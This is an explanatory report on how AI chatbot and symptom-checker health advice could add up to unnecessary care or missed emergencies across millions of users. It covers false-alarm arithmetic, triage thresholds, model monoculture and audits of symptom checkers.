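# Iatrogenic harm from AI health advice at population scale

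## What iatrogenic harm is and how many people ask AI about their health

Iatrogenic harm is harm that medical care causes. The word "iatrogenic" comes from the Greek for "physician". The harm can come from botched surgery, but also from a test, a diagnostic label or a treatment that a clinician gave in good faith. If an antibiotic for a sore throat gives someone diarrhea for a week, that is iatrogenic harm, even if the prescription was reasonable.

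About a third of American adults now ask AI chatbots about their health. Much of the advice they get is sensible, but over millions of conversations even sensible advice could add up to antibiotics, scans and hospital visits that people would have been better off without. It might also keep people at home, which would benefit those who had no reason to seek care but could harm those who badly needed it.

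*Overuse* is care whose expected harm to the patient exceeds its expected benefit. The usual example is an MRI scan for a backache that started last week, since the pain will probably go away by itself and the scan may well show unrelated worn discs. *Overdiagnosis*, by contrast, is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death, such as a tiny, slow-growing prostate cancer in an 85-year-old man who will die of something else.

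*Triage* means deciding how soon, and where, a person should get care. *Over-triage* is advice to seek more urgent care than the case needs, such as telling a parent to take a toddler with an ordinary cold to the emergency room. *Under-triage* is advice to seek less urgent care than needed, such as telling a man with crushing chest pain that he can book an appointment for later in the week.

Most of the worry about medical chatbots is about wrong advice. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026), a critique of one such chatbot, cites a study in which the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. Errors like that do great damage, but a doctor who read the transcript would easily recognize them.

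The harder case is advice that no doctor would object to. Someone might write at ten at night that their chest has felt tight since dinner. It's probably indigestion, but telling them to get it checked tonight is defensible, and plenty of doctors would tell a friend the same. If everyone whose chest feels tight after dinner gets that answer, emergency departments fill up with people who have indigestion, and some of them go home with a follow-up scan booked for an unrelated spot on the lung. Checking transcripts one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because no single transcript contains a mistake.

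### The arithmetic of false alarms

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 conversations about symptoms describe real emergencies. The system catches 95% of the emergencies, a share called its *sensitivity*. It also advises 10% of everyone else to seek emergency care. That 10% is its *false-alarm rate*, the share advised to seek a given level of care among people who do not need it.

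- There are 10,000 emergencies. The system catches 9,500 and misses 500.
- There are 990,000 other conversations. The system sends 99,000 of these people to emergency care for nothing.

So 108,500 people get the advice to go, and 9,500 of them need to. The *positive predictive value*, meaning the share of people advised to seek care who really have the need, is 9,500 divided by 108,500, or about 9%. For any sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and share of emergencies *p*, the formula is:

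positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A system that correctly identifies 95% of emergencies and 90% of non-emergencies is therefore wrong about ten times out of eleven when it sends someone to the hospital. Non-emergencies outnumber emergencies by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. If the system caught every emergency, its positive predictive value would rise only to 9.2%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 16%.

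The system's positive predictive value also depends heavily on who is asking. In a hospital waiting room, where perhaps 20% of people have a real emergency, the same system's positive predictive value rises to 70%. A developer who tests a system on cases rich in emergencies will therefore overestimate how well it performs among the general public.

The advice can still be good for the person who gets it. Before the conversation, a user in this example had a 1% chance of having an emergency. That chance is about 9% among users told to go in and about 1 in 1,800 among those told to stay home. At 9%, most people would want to see a doctor that night, and they would probably be right, so a false alarm is not automatically overuse. But the 99,000 visits still take up beds and staff, and much of that burden falls on other patients, who wait longer. Economists call this an *external cost*, a burden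 that a decision places on people other than the one who made it.

The example also leaves out the *counterfactual*, which is what the same people would have done without the AI advice. If everyone follows the advice, the system sends 108,500 people to the emergency room. That is a reduction if 150,000 of them would have gone anyway out of worry. If only 20,000 would have gone, the system has multiplied visits by more than five, even though its accuracy figures are the same in both cases.

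### The systems people use

The oldest of these tools are symptom checkers, programs built to ask set questions about symptoms and return possible causes or triage advice. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost anything. Users describe their problem in their own words and may leave out the detail that matters most. The reply is a few paragraphs long and can easily describe the problem as probably harmless while also recommending a doctor's visit, so it isn't always clear whether the user is being advised to seek care.

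A newer kind of product also draws on the user's own medical data. OpenAI opened one, ChatGPT Health, to a small group of early users on January 7, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, the food diary MyFitnessPal and the lab-testing service Function. OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", though its suggested uses included making sense of recent test results. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join.

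ChatGPT's health feature originally kept health conversations in a separate space, but more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So when OpenAI began rolling the feature out to American adults on July 23, including those on the free plan, it let ChatGPT use the connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission. Barnhart notes that Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity have announced similar products.

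Connected data could change the calculation above. People generally open a symptom checker because something hurts. Someone who has linked two years of blood tests and a watch that records their pulse has things to ask about even when nothing hurts, and the chance that anything is seriously wrong is then even lower. Many people were already sharing such data by hand months before the wide release. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll conducted in February and March by an American health-policy research organization, found that 13% of the public had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or other personal medical information to an AI tool.

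### How many people ask

The biggest numbers come from OpenAI, which reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so in a given week. Axios originally described the 40 million as Americans in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, but later corrected the story. Also in January, OpenAI said that over 230 million people ask "health and wellness" questions each week. By July it was reporting more than 300 million, a rise of about 30%.

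These figures are the company's own counts of people, not questions. They also cover many uses that have no bearing on iatrogenic harm. For example, a workout plan counts as wellness, and Americans send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance.

Polls give smaller numbers, but with clearer denominators. The earliest poll in the table below is *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which the nonprofit West Health produced with the pollster Gallup. KFF (2026) followed its winter poll with another in May. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey by the Pew Research Center. In July, the polling company YouGov asked where people turn first.

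| Poll | Dates | US adults polled | What the poll counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | 5,660 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI chatbots for health information in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
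| YouGov | July 2026 | 2,494 | Turned to AI first for health information in the last three months | 8% |

The wording differs from row to row, so the table doesn't show a trend. The best evidence of one comes from KFF, which put monthly use at 17% in June 2024 and 29% two years later. A reasonable summary is that about a third of American adults have used AI this way, most of them fairly regularly.

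OpenAI published a far higher figure in January, writing that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the previous three months. Axios describes the survey behind that report as one of ChatGPT users, which would explain the gap.

More people still get health information from health professionals than from AI. PBS compared recent polls and found that about 8 in 10 adults had gone to a health professional for information in the past year, and about 3 in 10 had gone to AI. In the YouGov poll, 24% of people had turned first to a search engine, 22% to a professional and 8% to AI.

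### What they ask, and why

The uses that matter most here come just before a decision about care. In the Pew survey, 25% of all adults said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. West Health equates a quarter of American adults with 66 million people, so the 15% who use a chatbot to help decide about a doctor's visit would be roughly 40 million (the match with OpenAI's daily figure is a coincidence).

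West Health found that people who had asked AI about health in the previous 30 days most often asked about everyday matters such as nutrition or exercise (59%) and physical symptoms (58%). Fewer had asked about medication side effects (46%) or wanted help interpreting medical information (44%).

Speed is the most common motive. In KFF's survey, 65% of users said getting information quickly was a major reason, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Money and access motivate a smaller group. West Health found that 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Advice to see a doctor is likely to affect these two groups differently. It may lead a well-insured person to get an appointment and tests, but may only worry someone who can't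 pay.

OpenAI emphasizes that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That share is less striking than it sounds because 15 of the 24 hours in a day fall outside that window, although people sleep through many of them. Still, a large share of users get their answer when the family doctor's office is closed. If the answer is that they need to be examined right away, the emergency room may be the only place open.

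Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those 65 and older. Heart attacks, strokes and most cancers are diseases of later life, so the age group most likely to ask is the least likely to have them, which lowers the positive predictive value of any alarm. This age gap may be shrinking. A report by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, titled *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found that use grew most among adults 45 and older and first-time users.

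In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% were dissatisfied. These ratings are encouraging about individual conversations but are weak evidence about total harm, because someone who spent four hours in an emergency room to learn that they had indigestion may still be grateful for the advice to go.

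The possible total depends on how many people ask about their own symptoms, and there is little public data on that. Barnhart cites an analysis of more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from January 2026, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Health accounts for little more than 5% of ChatGPT messages, so a share that high makes sense only if the sample consisted of health conversations. If the same fraction held for the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, about 60 million of them would be asking about their own symptoms or conditions. Each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate would then mean about 600,000 more people a week being advised to seek care they didn't need. This estimate is crude because it borrows a ratio from a different chatbot and includes people who were only asking about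 an illness they already knew they had. Even if it is ten times too high, one percentage point would still affect 60,000 people a week.

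## How sensible advice to individuals can add up to harm

Nobody knows in advance which visits to a doctor will turn out to be unnecessary. Someone with a tight chest and the chatbot that answers them can only estimate the probability that a visit is needed. How high that probability must be before care is worthwhile depends on whether you count the effects on everyone or only on the person who gets the care. A small model shows the difference, using illustrative inputs chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

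### The threshold for one person and for everyone

Let *p* be the chance that a person has a serious disease. If they do, care brings them a benefit *B*. If they don't, it does them harm *H*, for instance through a drug's side effects. On average, care is worthwhile for the person when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

or, rearranged, when *p* is above *H* / (*B* + *H*). Say *B* is 100 and *H* is 5, in some unit of health. The threshold is then 5/105, or 4.8%. It's that low because treating a sick person does twenty times as much good as treating a healthy person does harm.

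Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. Below the lower threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the physician should test before deciding whether to treat, and above the higher one, the physician should treat without testing.

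Suppose each use of care also harms other people by *E* = 5 units, because the next patient waits longer or antibiotic resistance spreads a little further. Care is then worthwhile overall only when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *E*, which raises the threshold to (*H* + *E*) / (*B* + *H*), or 9.5%. Someone with a 7% chance of serious disease falls between the two thresholds. They gain 2.35 units on average by getting care, but other people lose 5, so advice that is right for them does net harm to the population.

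The triage system from the earlier example falls in the same gap, since the people it sends to emergency care have, on average, an 8.8% chance of needing it. Suppose they all go and none of them would have gone otherwise. The 9,500 real emergencies gain 950,000 units and the 99,000 false alarms lose 495,000, a net gain of 455,000 for users. But each of the 108,500 visits does 5 units of harm to other people, or 542,500 in total. The system has therefore done a net 87,500 units of harm, even though its advice was, on average, good for the people who took it. With a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 10%, it would have done about 407,500 units of net good.

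That conclusion depends on *E*, the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If *E* were 4 instead of 5, the system would see a small net benefit. *E* also varies, because an extra patient does almost no harm to other people in an empty emergency department and a lot in a full one. The same advice could therefore be fine on Tuesday morning and harmful on Saturday night.

*E* can also be negative, because an antibiotic that cures someone also stops them from infecting others, as *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use* points out. If the net benefit to others were 3 units, the threshold would fall to 1.9%, and the concern would be advice to stay home. Individual and public interests also don't always conflict. In one scenario modeled in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, a person with a mild infection gains from extra treatment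 while few others take it. Once many do, resistant bacteria are so common that the person would do better with less treatment than average.

It seems right for a chatbot to ignore *E* in a single conversation. Someone who asks for advice wants to know what's best for them, and few people would trust an adviser that kept them home to shorten the queue. But someone still has to decide how often the system as a whole sends people in, and doctors aren't a neutral benchmark for that. In the formal model in *Influencing Primary Care Antibiotic Prescription Behavior Using Financial Incentives*, providers who value their time set the prescribing threshold below the level that would be best for patients, while the payer wants a higher one because of drug costs and the social harm of resistance.

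Chatbots have thresholds too, whether or not anyone chose them. Any model that outputs a clinical decision makes an implicit trade-off (*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026). Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) worked out these trade-offs in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They gave models 1,248 variants of cases written by clinicians, asking in one query how likely the patient was to need emergency care and in a separate query what the patient should do. A model that sends people to emergency care whenever its own estimate exceeds 10% treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

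The ratios differed a lot between models and changed with how much a model reasoned before answering. In the invented example, the right ratio is 20 to 1 if only the patient is considered and 9.5 to 1 if other people are too. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent could reasonably want different ones.

### Visits added and visits avoided

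The figure of 87,500 units of harm was based on the assumption that everyone sent to the hospital would otherwise have stayed home. Many would have gone anyway, and a chatbot that reassures people like them reduces the number of visits.

Take *N* people who do not need care. A share *g* of them would have gone anyway. The system tells a share *f* to go, which is its false-alarm rate, and tells the rest to stay home. Its advice changes the outcome in two groups:

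- People who would have stayed home but hear "go" make up (1 − *g*)*f* of the total. If a share *a* of them follow the advice, those are added visits.
- People who would have gone but hear "stay" make up *g*(1 − *f*). If a share *s* of them follow the advice, those are avoided visits.

The net change in unneeded visits is therefore

*N*[(1 − *g*)*fa* − *g*(1 − *f*)*s*]

Suppose that *N* is 990,000, as in the earlier example, and that 20% would have gone anyway. Suppose also that half of the would-be stayers follow advice to go, and that 30% of the would-be goers follow advice to stay.

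| False-alarm rate | Visits added | Visits avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39,600 | 53,500 | 13,900 fewer |
| 13% | 51,700 | 51,700 | none |
| 65% | 257,400 | 20,800 | 236,600 more |

The break-even point is *gs* / [(1 − *g*)*a* + *gs*], and each percentage point of *f* above it adds about 4,600 visits.

The 65% false-alarm rate comes from a real product. *CARE-Bench* (2026), citing the original study, reports that ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of the test cases that needed only care at home. The 10% figure also fits that product, which sent about 10% of non-emergency cases in the same study to the emergency department, according to Yamin and colleagues. The two figures are compatible because they concern different levels of care. A chatbot can rarely send people to the emergency department unnecessarily and still often tell them to see a doctor about something that would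 clear up by itself. It might then reduce emergency visits but increase demand for family doctors' appointments.

The break-even false-alarm rate depends heavily on the other inputs. If half of the people would have gone anyway, the system can have a false-alarm rate of up to 38% before it adds visits, but if only 5% would have gone, the limit is 3%. Among people who feel well but ask about an odd reading on their watch, *g* may be close to zero. If it is 2%, the limit is 1.2%, which would be very hard for any system to meet. The same chatbot could therefore reduce unneeded visits among people with symptoms and increase them among people without symptoms who ask about device readings.

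The formula also makes simplifications that could change the result. It gives worried and unworried people the same chance of a false alarm, although worried people probably describe their symptoms in more alarming terms. If people who already planned to go had a 30% chance of a false alarm, while those who planned to stay home still had a 10% chance, the reduction of 13,900 visits would shrink to about 2,000. People might also stop listening to a system that repeatedly sends them in unnecessarily, which would lower *a* and limit the harm. Some of the avoided visits may only be postponed.

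This leaves out the people who do need care, who benefit when advice brings them in and are harmed when it keeps them away. Suppose that 60% of the 10,000 people with real emergencies would have gone anyway, and that they follow advice at the same rates as everyone else. A system that catches 95% of emergencies brings in 1,900 people who would have stayed home and keeps away 90 who would have gone, a net gain of about 1,810. A system that misses 51.6% of them, as ChatGPT Health did on test cases, brings in 970 and keeps away 930. The net gain falls to about 40, even though the system still gives thousands of people with emergencies the right advice.

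Testing the AI alone therefore can't show whether its advice raises or lowers the number of unneeded visits. Researchers can estimate *f* from written cases, but the other three inputs depend on what people would have done without the advice and how they respond to it. Measuring those inputs requires observing real users, preferably alongside similar people who got no AI advice.

### A thousand doctors or one model

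Doctors also send home some patients who should stay, and call in others who don't need to be seen. But a million patients spread across 1,000 doctors are subject to 1,000 different sets of habits, which offers some protection that a single model doesn't.

Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 1,000 patients, and each doctor sends patients for further care somewhat more or less often than would be ideal. These biases average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a typical doctor causes about 50 visits too many or too few. If the biases are independent, most of these errors cancel out, and the typical net error across all million patients is 50 × √1,000, or about 1,600 visits.

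If one model advises all million people, with a bias drawn from the same distribution, the errors don't cancel, and the typical error is 5% of a million, or 50,000 visits. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized this kind of concern in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would, because its failures are correlated.

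The average error is zero in both cases, so the model isn't expected to cause more unneeded visits than the doctors. But its total error could be much larger in either direction. It could as easily cause 50,000 too few visits as 50,000 too many, and some of the people who stayed home would have needed care. The size of the error matters because hospitals can handle 1,600 unexpected patients far more easily than 50,000, and because the harm to other people grows as the beds fill up.

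The comparison also depends on the doctors being independent, and they aren't. They learn from similar textbooks, follow the same guidelines and worry about the same lawsuits. Even a weak correlation between their biases undoes most of the canceling:

| Correlation between doctors' biases | Typical error, in visits | Equivalent number of independent doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,200 | 91 |
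| 0.1 | 15,900 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 35,400 | 2 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 |

The last column divides the number of doctors *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1) times the correlation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same idea to AI forecasters and finds that ten copies of one model are worth only about 1.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, which seems plausible for people who went to similar medical schools, 1,000 doctors are worth about ten. They would still have a typical error only a third as large as the single model's, so the argument still holds, but less strongly.

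A bias that all doctors share is worse still, because their errors don't cancel out. If fear of lawsuits makes every doctor send in 5% more patients than they should, that causes 50,000 unneeded visits without any AI. A model with a smaller bias would be an improvement. However, health systems have had decades to build capacity around the doctors' bias.

In December 2022, for example, doctors and patients in England changed their behavior together during a surge of group A streptococcus, a bacterium that usually causes nothing worse than a sore throat or scarlet fever but occasionally kills. On December 2, after news reports of children's deaths, the UK Health Security Agency urged parents to contact their family doctor or NHS 111, the national advice line, if they suspected scarlet fever. Three days later it advised clinicians to lower their threshold for giving antibiotics to children with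 symptoms, as *Incidence and treatment of group A streptococcal infections during covid-19 pandemic* recounts.

*Dynamics of public health messaging and healthcare activity in children* (Creavin, Kipping and Hay, 2026) compared the following week with a normal winter week. Contacts with NHS 111 about children's sore throats were up 953%, and family doctors' consultations for them were up 356%. Prescriptions of penicillin V, the usual treatment, were 134% above the winter average that month. The drug ran short, and doctors switched to other antibiotics.

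The messages were not the only reason consultations rose. Serious infections in children had risen to more than twice their previous weekly peak, and respiratory viruses such as flu may have added to the numbers. But there were only about two confirmed invasive infections for every 1,000 sore-throat consultations, and consultations soon fell back towards normal even though the bacterium was still circulating. Each worried parent had a good reason to call, since 48 children died between September and May, but together these parents put family doctors and emergency departments under enormous strain. A popular chatbot that began to recommend same-day care for every feverish child could have a similar effect, even without an outbreak.

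### How much advice varies within a model

The one-model calculation assumes that a model applies the same bias to everyone. A language model's output is partly random, so it could give different people different answers, but the evidence suggests that its answers vary much less than doctors' answers do.

The most direct comparison is in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek a survey that 137 American primary-care physicians had answered in 2017. The survey described two patients, both smokers with obesity and high blood pressure. For each preventive service, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, the physicians rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to discuss it, once for a 40-minute visit and once for a visit with only five minutes to spare. Each model answered the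 survey 137 times, each time playing a doctor of a different age, sex, experience, workload and type of practice.

The table gives the median standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much the doctors, or one model's simulated doctors, disagreed about a typical service.

| Patient and visit | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, long visit | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| First patient, short visit | 1.39 | 0.55 |
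| Second patient, long visit | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, short visit | 1.33 | 0.53 |

This spread is within each model, and the models also differed considerably from one another. In the first patient's short visit, 62 of the 137 physicians said they would probably or definitely discuss diet. GPT-5-mini gave one of those answers in 41 of its 137 runs, GPT-4.1-mini in 4, and both DeepSeek models in none.

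Judging by those numbers, the most important effect of low variation may be that it turns a split among doctors into mostly one-sided advice. When doctors nearly all agreed about a service, the models agreed with them 94% of the time. When doctors were split, the models mostly came down on one side and made the service a priority only 21% of the time. As a result, almost no patients would get advice that almost half would have received from doctors. Here the models left a service out, but the same tendency could just as easily turn a test that 60% of doctors would order into one that everyone gets.

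The study probably overstates the contrast with doctors. It covered only two patients, and the simulated doctors differed only in a few demographic details, which were unlikely to change a model's answer much. Real doctors also differ in their training, their patients and the mistakes they remember. The physicians' answers were also eight years older than the models', although the models were instructed to follow the standards of May 2017. Less variation isn't necessarily worse, either. In three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models chose services that would add more years of life per service than the physicians' choices.

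*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in harder decisions. The team wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the cases, neither answer won more than 70% of the 25 physicians who responded. Twelve models then answered each case ten times. Eleven of them gave the same answer all ten times in the typical case, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

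Each physician answered only once, so a physician might also be consistent if asked ten times. This hardly matters for the population, because patients see many physicians, while millions of users may consult the same model. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a deployment monoculture. They also cite research showing that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives do. If so, a widely used model that consistently favored intervention could raise spending across a country.

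### How alike different models are

Different people use different chatbots, which could restore some of the canceling of errors. If five models with independent biases shared the million users equally, the typical error would fall from 50,000 visits to about 22,400. If the models' biases had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 38,700. How much the errors cancel therefore depends on whether models from different companies make the same mistakes.

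Models seem fairly diverse in their values. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and fairness, and found no significant difference between the diversity of the models and that of the physicians. Models are more alike in their factual errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to general-knowledge questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models' remaining mistakes will become more alike as the models improve.

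The medical evidence mostly suggests that different models tend to make errors on the same cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. On average, 12% of answers were wrong in a way that could seriously harm a patient, but on each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the models made such an error. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 cases. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, most noticeably when both parties were wrong. Those five models are now very old, though.

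*LiveMedBench* (2026), by contrast, compares the 100 medical cases on which each model did worst and calls the overlap low, with an average similarity score of 0.24. That score means two models typically shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases. If the benchmark had 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce an overlap of 10, so 39 could equally well count as high.

This is a general problem with such comparisons. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on how you assume independent models would behave, and on which models and questions you include. Even very different models tend to fail on hard questions. That distinction matters for explaining why models err together, but when many people get the same bad advice, they are harmed whatever the reason.

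Doctors are another source of diversity, because when a chatbot sends someone to the clinic, a doctor still decides whether to order a scan. In Zöller and colleagues' data, when a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, an individual physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time. This safeguard weakens once doctors use the same tools as their patients, because a doctor who agrees with the chatbot may not be giving an independent opinion. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which physicians who saw incorrect AI recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training on AI. Doctors can also influence the model. In another trial cited in the paper, a model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first.

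### When the model changes

A profession takes years to change its habits, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and everyone who asks the next day gets the new model's advice.

New versions of a model answer medical questions differently. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tests models on 211 mistakes confirmed by medical experts and finds that newer versions such as GPT-5.2 avoided some mistakes that GPT-5.1 had made. But an update can also move the threshold for sending people to a doctor without making the model any better at telling who is sick. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, several leading models were about equally good at ranking cases by urgency, yet their default false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 28%. With the same made-up inputs as before, switching from a model with the lowest rate to one with the highest would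 add about 73,000 unneeded visits per million people.

When Yamin and colleagues told models in plain language how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, most of the more capable ones changed their advice accordingly. So a company could move the threshold for every user without a new model, by adding one sentence to its chatbot's hidden instructions. This could also quickly fix a bad threshold, which is a real advantage over doctors, who can't all be corrected with one instruction.

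But someone has to notice the problem first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals repeat their safety checks after every significant version change, and admit that this will be hardest where updates are frequent. Small shifts are also easy to miss. Suppose an update raises the false-alarm rate from 12% to 15%, which would mean about 13,700 more unneeded visits per million people. If the company tests each version on a fresh set of 500 non-emergency cases, the difference between the two results will typically vary by about 2 points by chance, so a real 3-point increase could easily be mistaken for random variation.

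## What studies of symptom checkers found

Researchers tested symptom checkers for years before chatbots could answer medical questions, so these older programs have the longest record of how often automated advice sends people to care they don't need. Most of the tests predate 2025, and many of the programs have since changed or disappeared. Symptom checkers remain much better at recognizing an emergency than at recognizing when someone can safely stay home.

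### How a symptom checker reaches its advice

A typical symptom checker asks for a main complaint and then asks about warning signs, which doctors call red flags. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024) evaluated a Swiss program that has questionnaires for 125 common complaints. The program recommends how soon and where to seek care based on the red flags a user reports. If the user answers "unclear" to five or more questions, it recommends seeing a doctor immediately.

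The symptom checker with the easiest rules to follow is a Turkish tablet program that Önler, Serin and Caglar built for emergency departments and describe in *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026). It asks about the most urgent signs first, and a single "yes" settles the category. Patients who answer "no" move on to less urgent signs. For complaints such as headache, patients who still have no category rate their pain from 0 to 10 on a slider, and a score of 5 or more makes the case urgent. The slider started at 5, and 26% of the recorded scores were exactly 5, so some patients were probably classed as urgent because they didn't move it. Clinicians judged only 39% of the patients who scored 5 to 7 to be urgent.

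Rules like these skew advice toward more urgent care, because one alarming answer raises the urgency and no reassuring answer can lower it. Suppose a program asks ten questions about red flags, and someone with a harmless complaint has a 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each. If the answers are independent, about 40% of people with harmless complaints will trigger at least one false alarm.

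### Tests on written cases

Most studies have used vignettes, which are short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. A tester types each case into the program and compares the advice with that answer. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't involve patients.

Semigran and colleagues published the first large audit in 2015, testing 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. Of these, 15 needed emergency care, 15 needed a doctor less urgently and 15 needed only care at home. The programs put the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a later review. The programs that offered triage advice got it right 57% of the time, ranging from 33% for the worst program to 78% for the best.

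In 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues ran the same vignettes through 22 apps, reporting the results in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022). The median app's accuracy had barely changed, from 59% in 2015 to 56%, but over-triage errors had gone from 2.8 times as common as under-triage errors to almost equally common. The table combines the team's counts for the apps that could recommend self-care, 11 in the first audit and 17 in the second.

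| Advice on the 45 vignettes | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Other cases sent to emergency care | 25% | 8% |
| Self-care cases sent to any professional | 54% | 54% |

The drop from 79% to 57% is alarming for someone having a heart attack. But in a population where 1% of conversations describe emergencies, as in the earlier example, the change would mean about 2,200 more missed emergencies and 169,000 fewer false alarms per million conversations, or 77 false alarms avoided for each extra emergency missed. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the invented ratio used earlier, the 2020 apps were better overall. Family doctors' workload would not have fallen, though, because the apps still sent more than half of the self-care cases to a professional.

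Some of this change may reflect which apps were available, as only 8 of the 15 triage programs from the first audit still existed. Better diagnosis wouldn't necessarily have improved the triage advice. In both audits, the programs gave the wrong triage advice in about 38% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly. In 2015, nine out of ten of those errors were over-triage.

The imbalance between emergencies and milder cases also appears in most studies that looked for it. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies, three of which reported accuracy by urgency. In the 2015 audit, programs gave the right advice for 80% of emergencies and 55% of non-urgent cases. An Australian audit from 2020 found a wider gap, 63% against 30%. A study of eye diseases found the reverse, with 39% for emergencies and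 88% for non-urgent cases. That study tested one program on 42 vignettes, so its estimate for emergencies is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 14% to 64%). Still, some eye emergencies, such as a detached retina, are painless, and a program designed around general complaints could easily miss them.

Later researchers doubted that the standard vignettes resembled what a worried person would type. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tested 12 symptom checkers on 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 49% on the standard vignettes. The ranking also changed, with the British NHS 111 service rising from eighth to joint first and Drugs.com falling from first to joint seventh. The scoring probably explains part of the higher accuracy, because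 two people entered each post and the team counted a program as correct if either of them got the right advice, whereas the older results came from a single tester.

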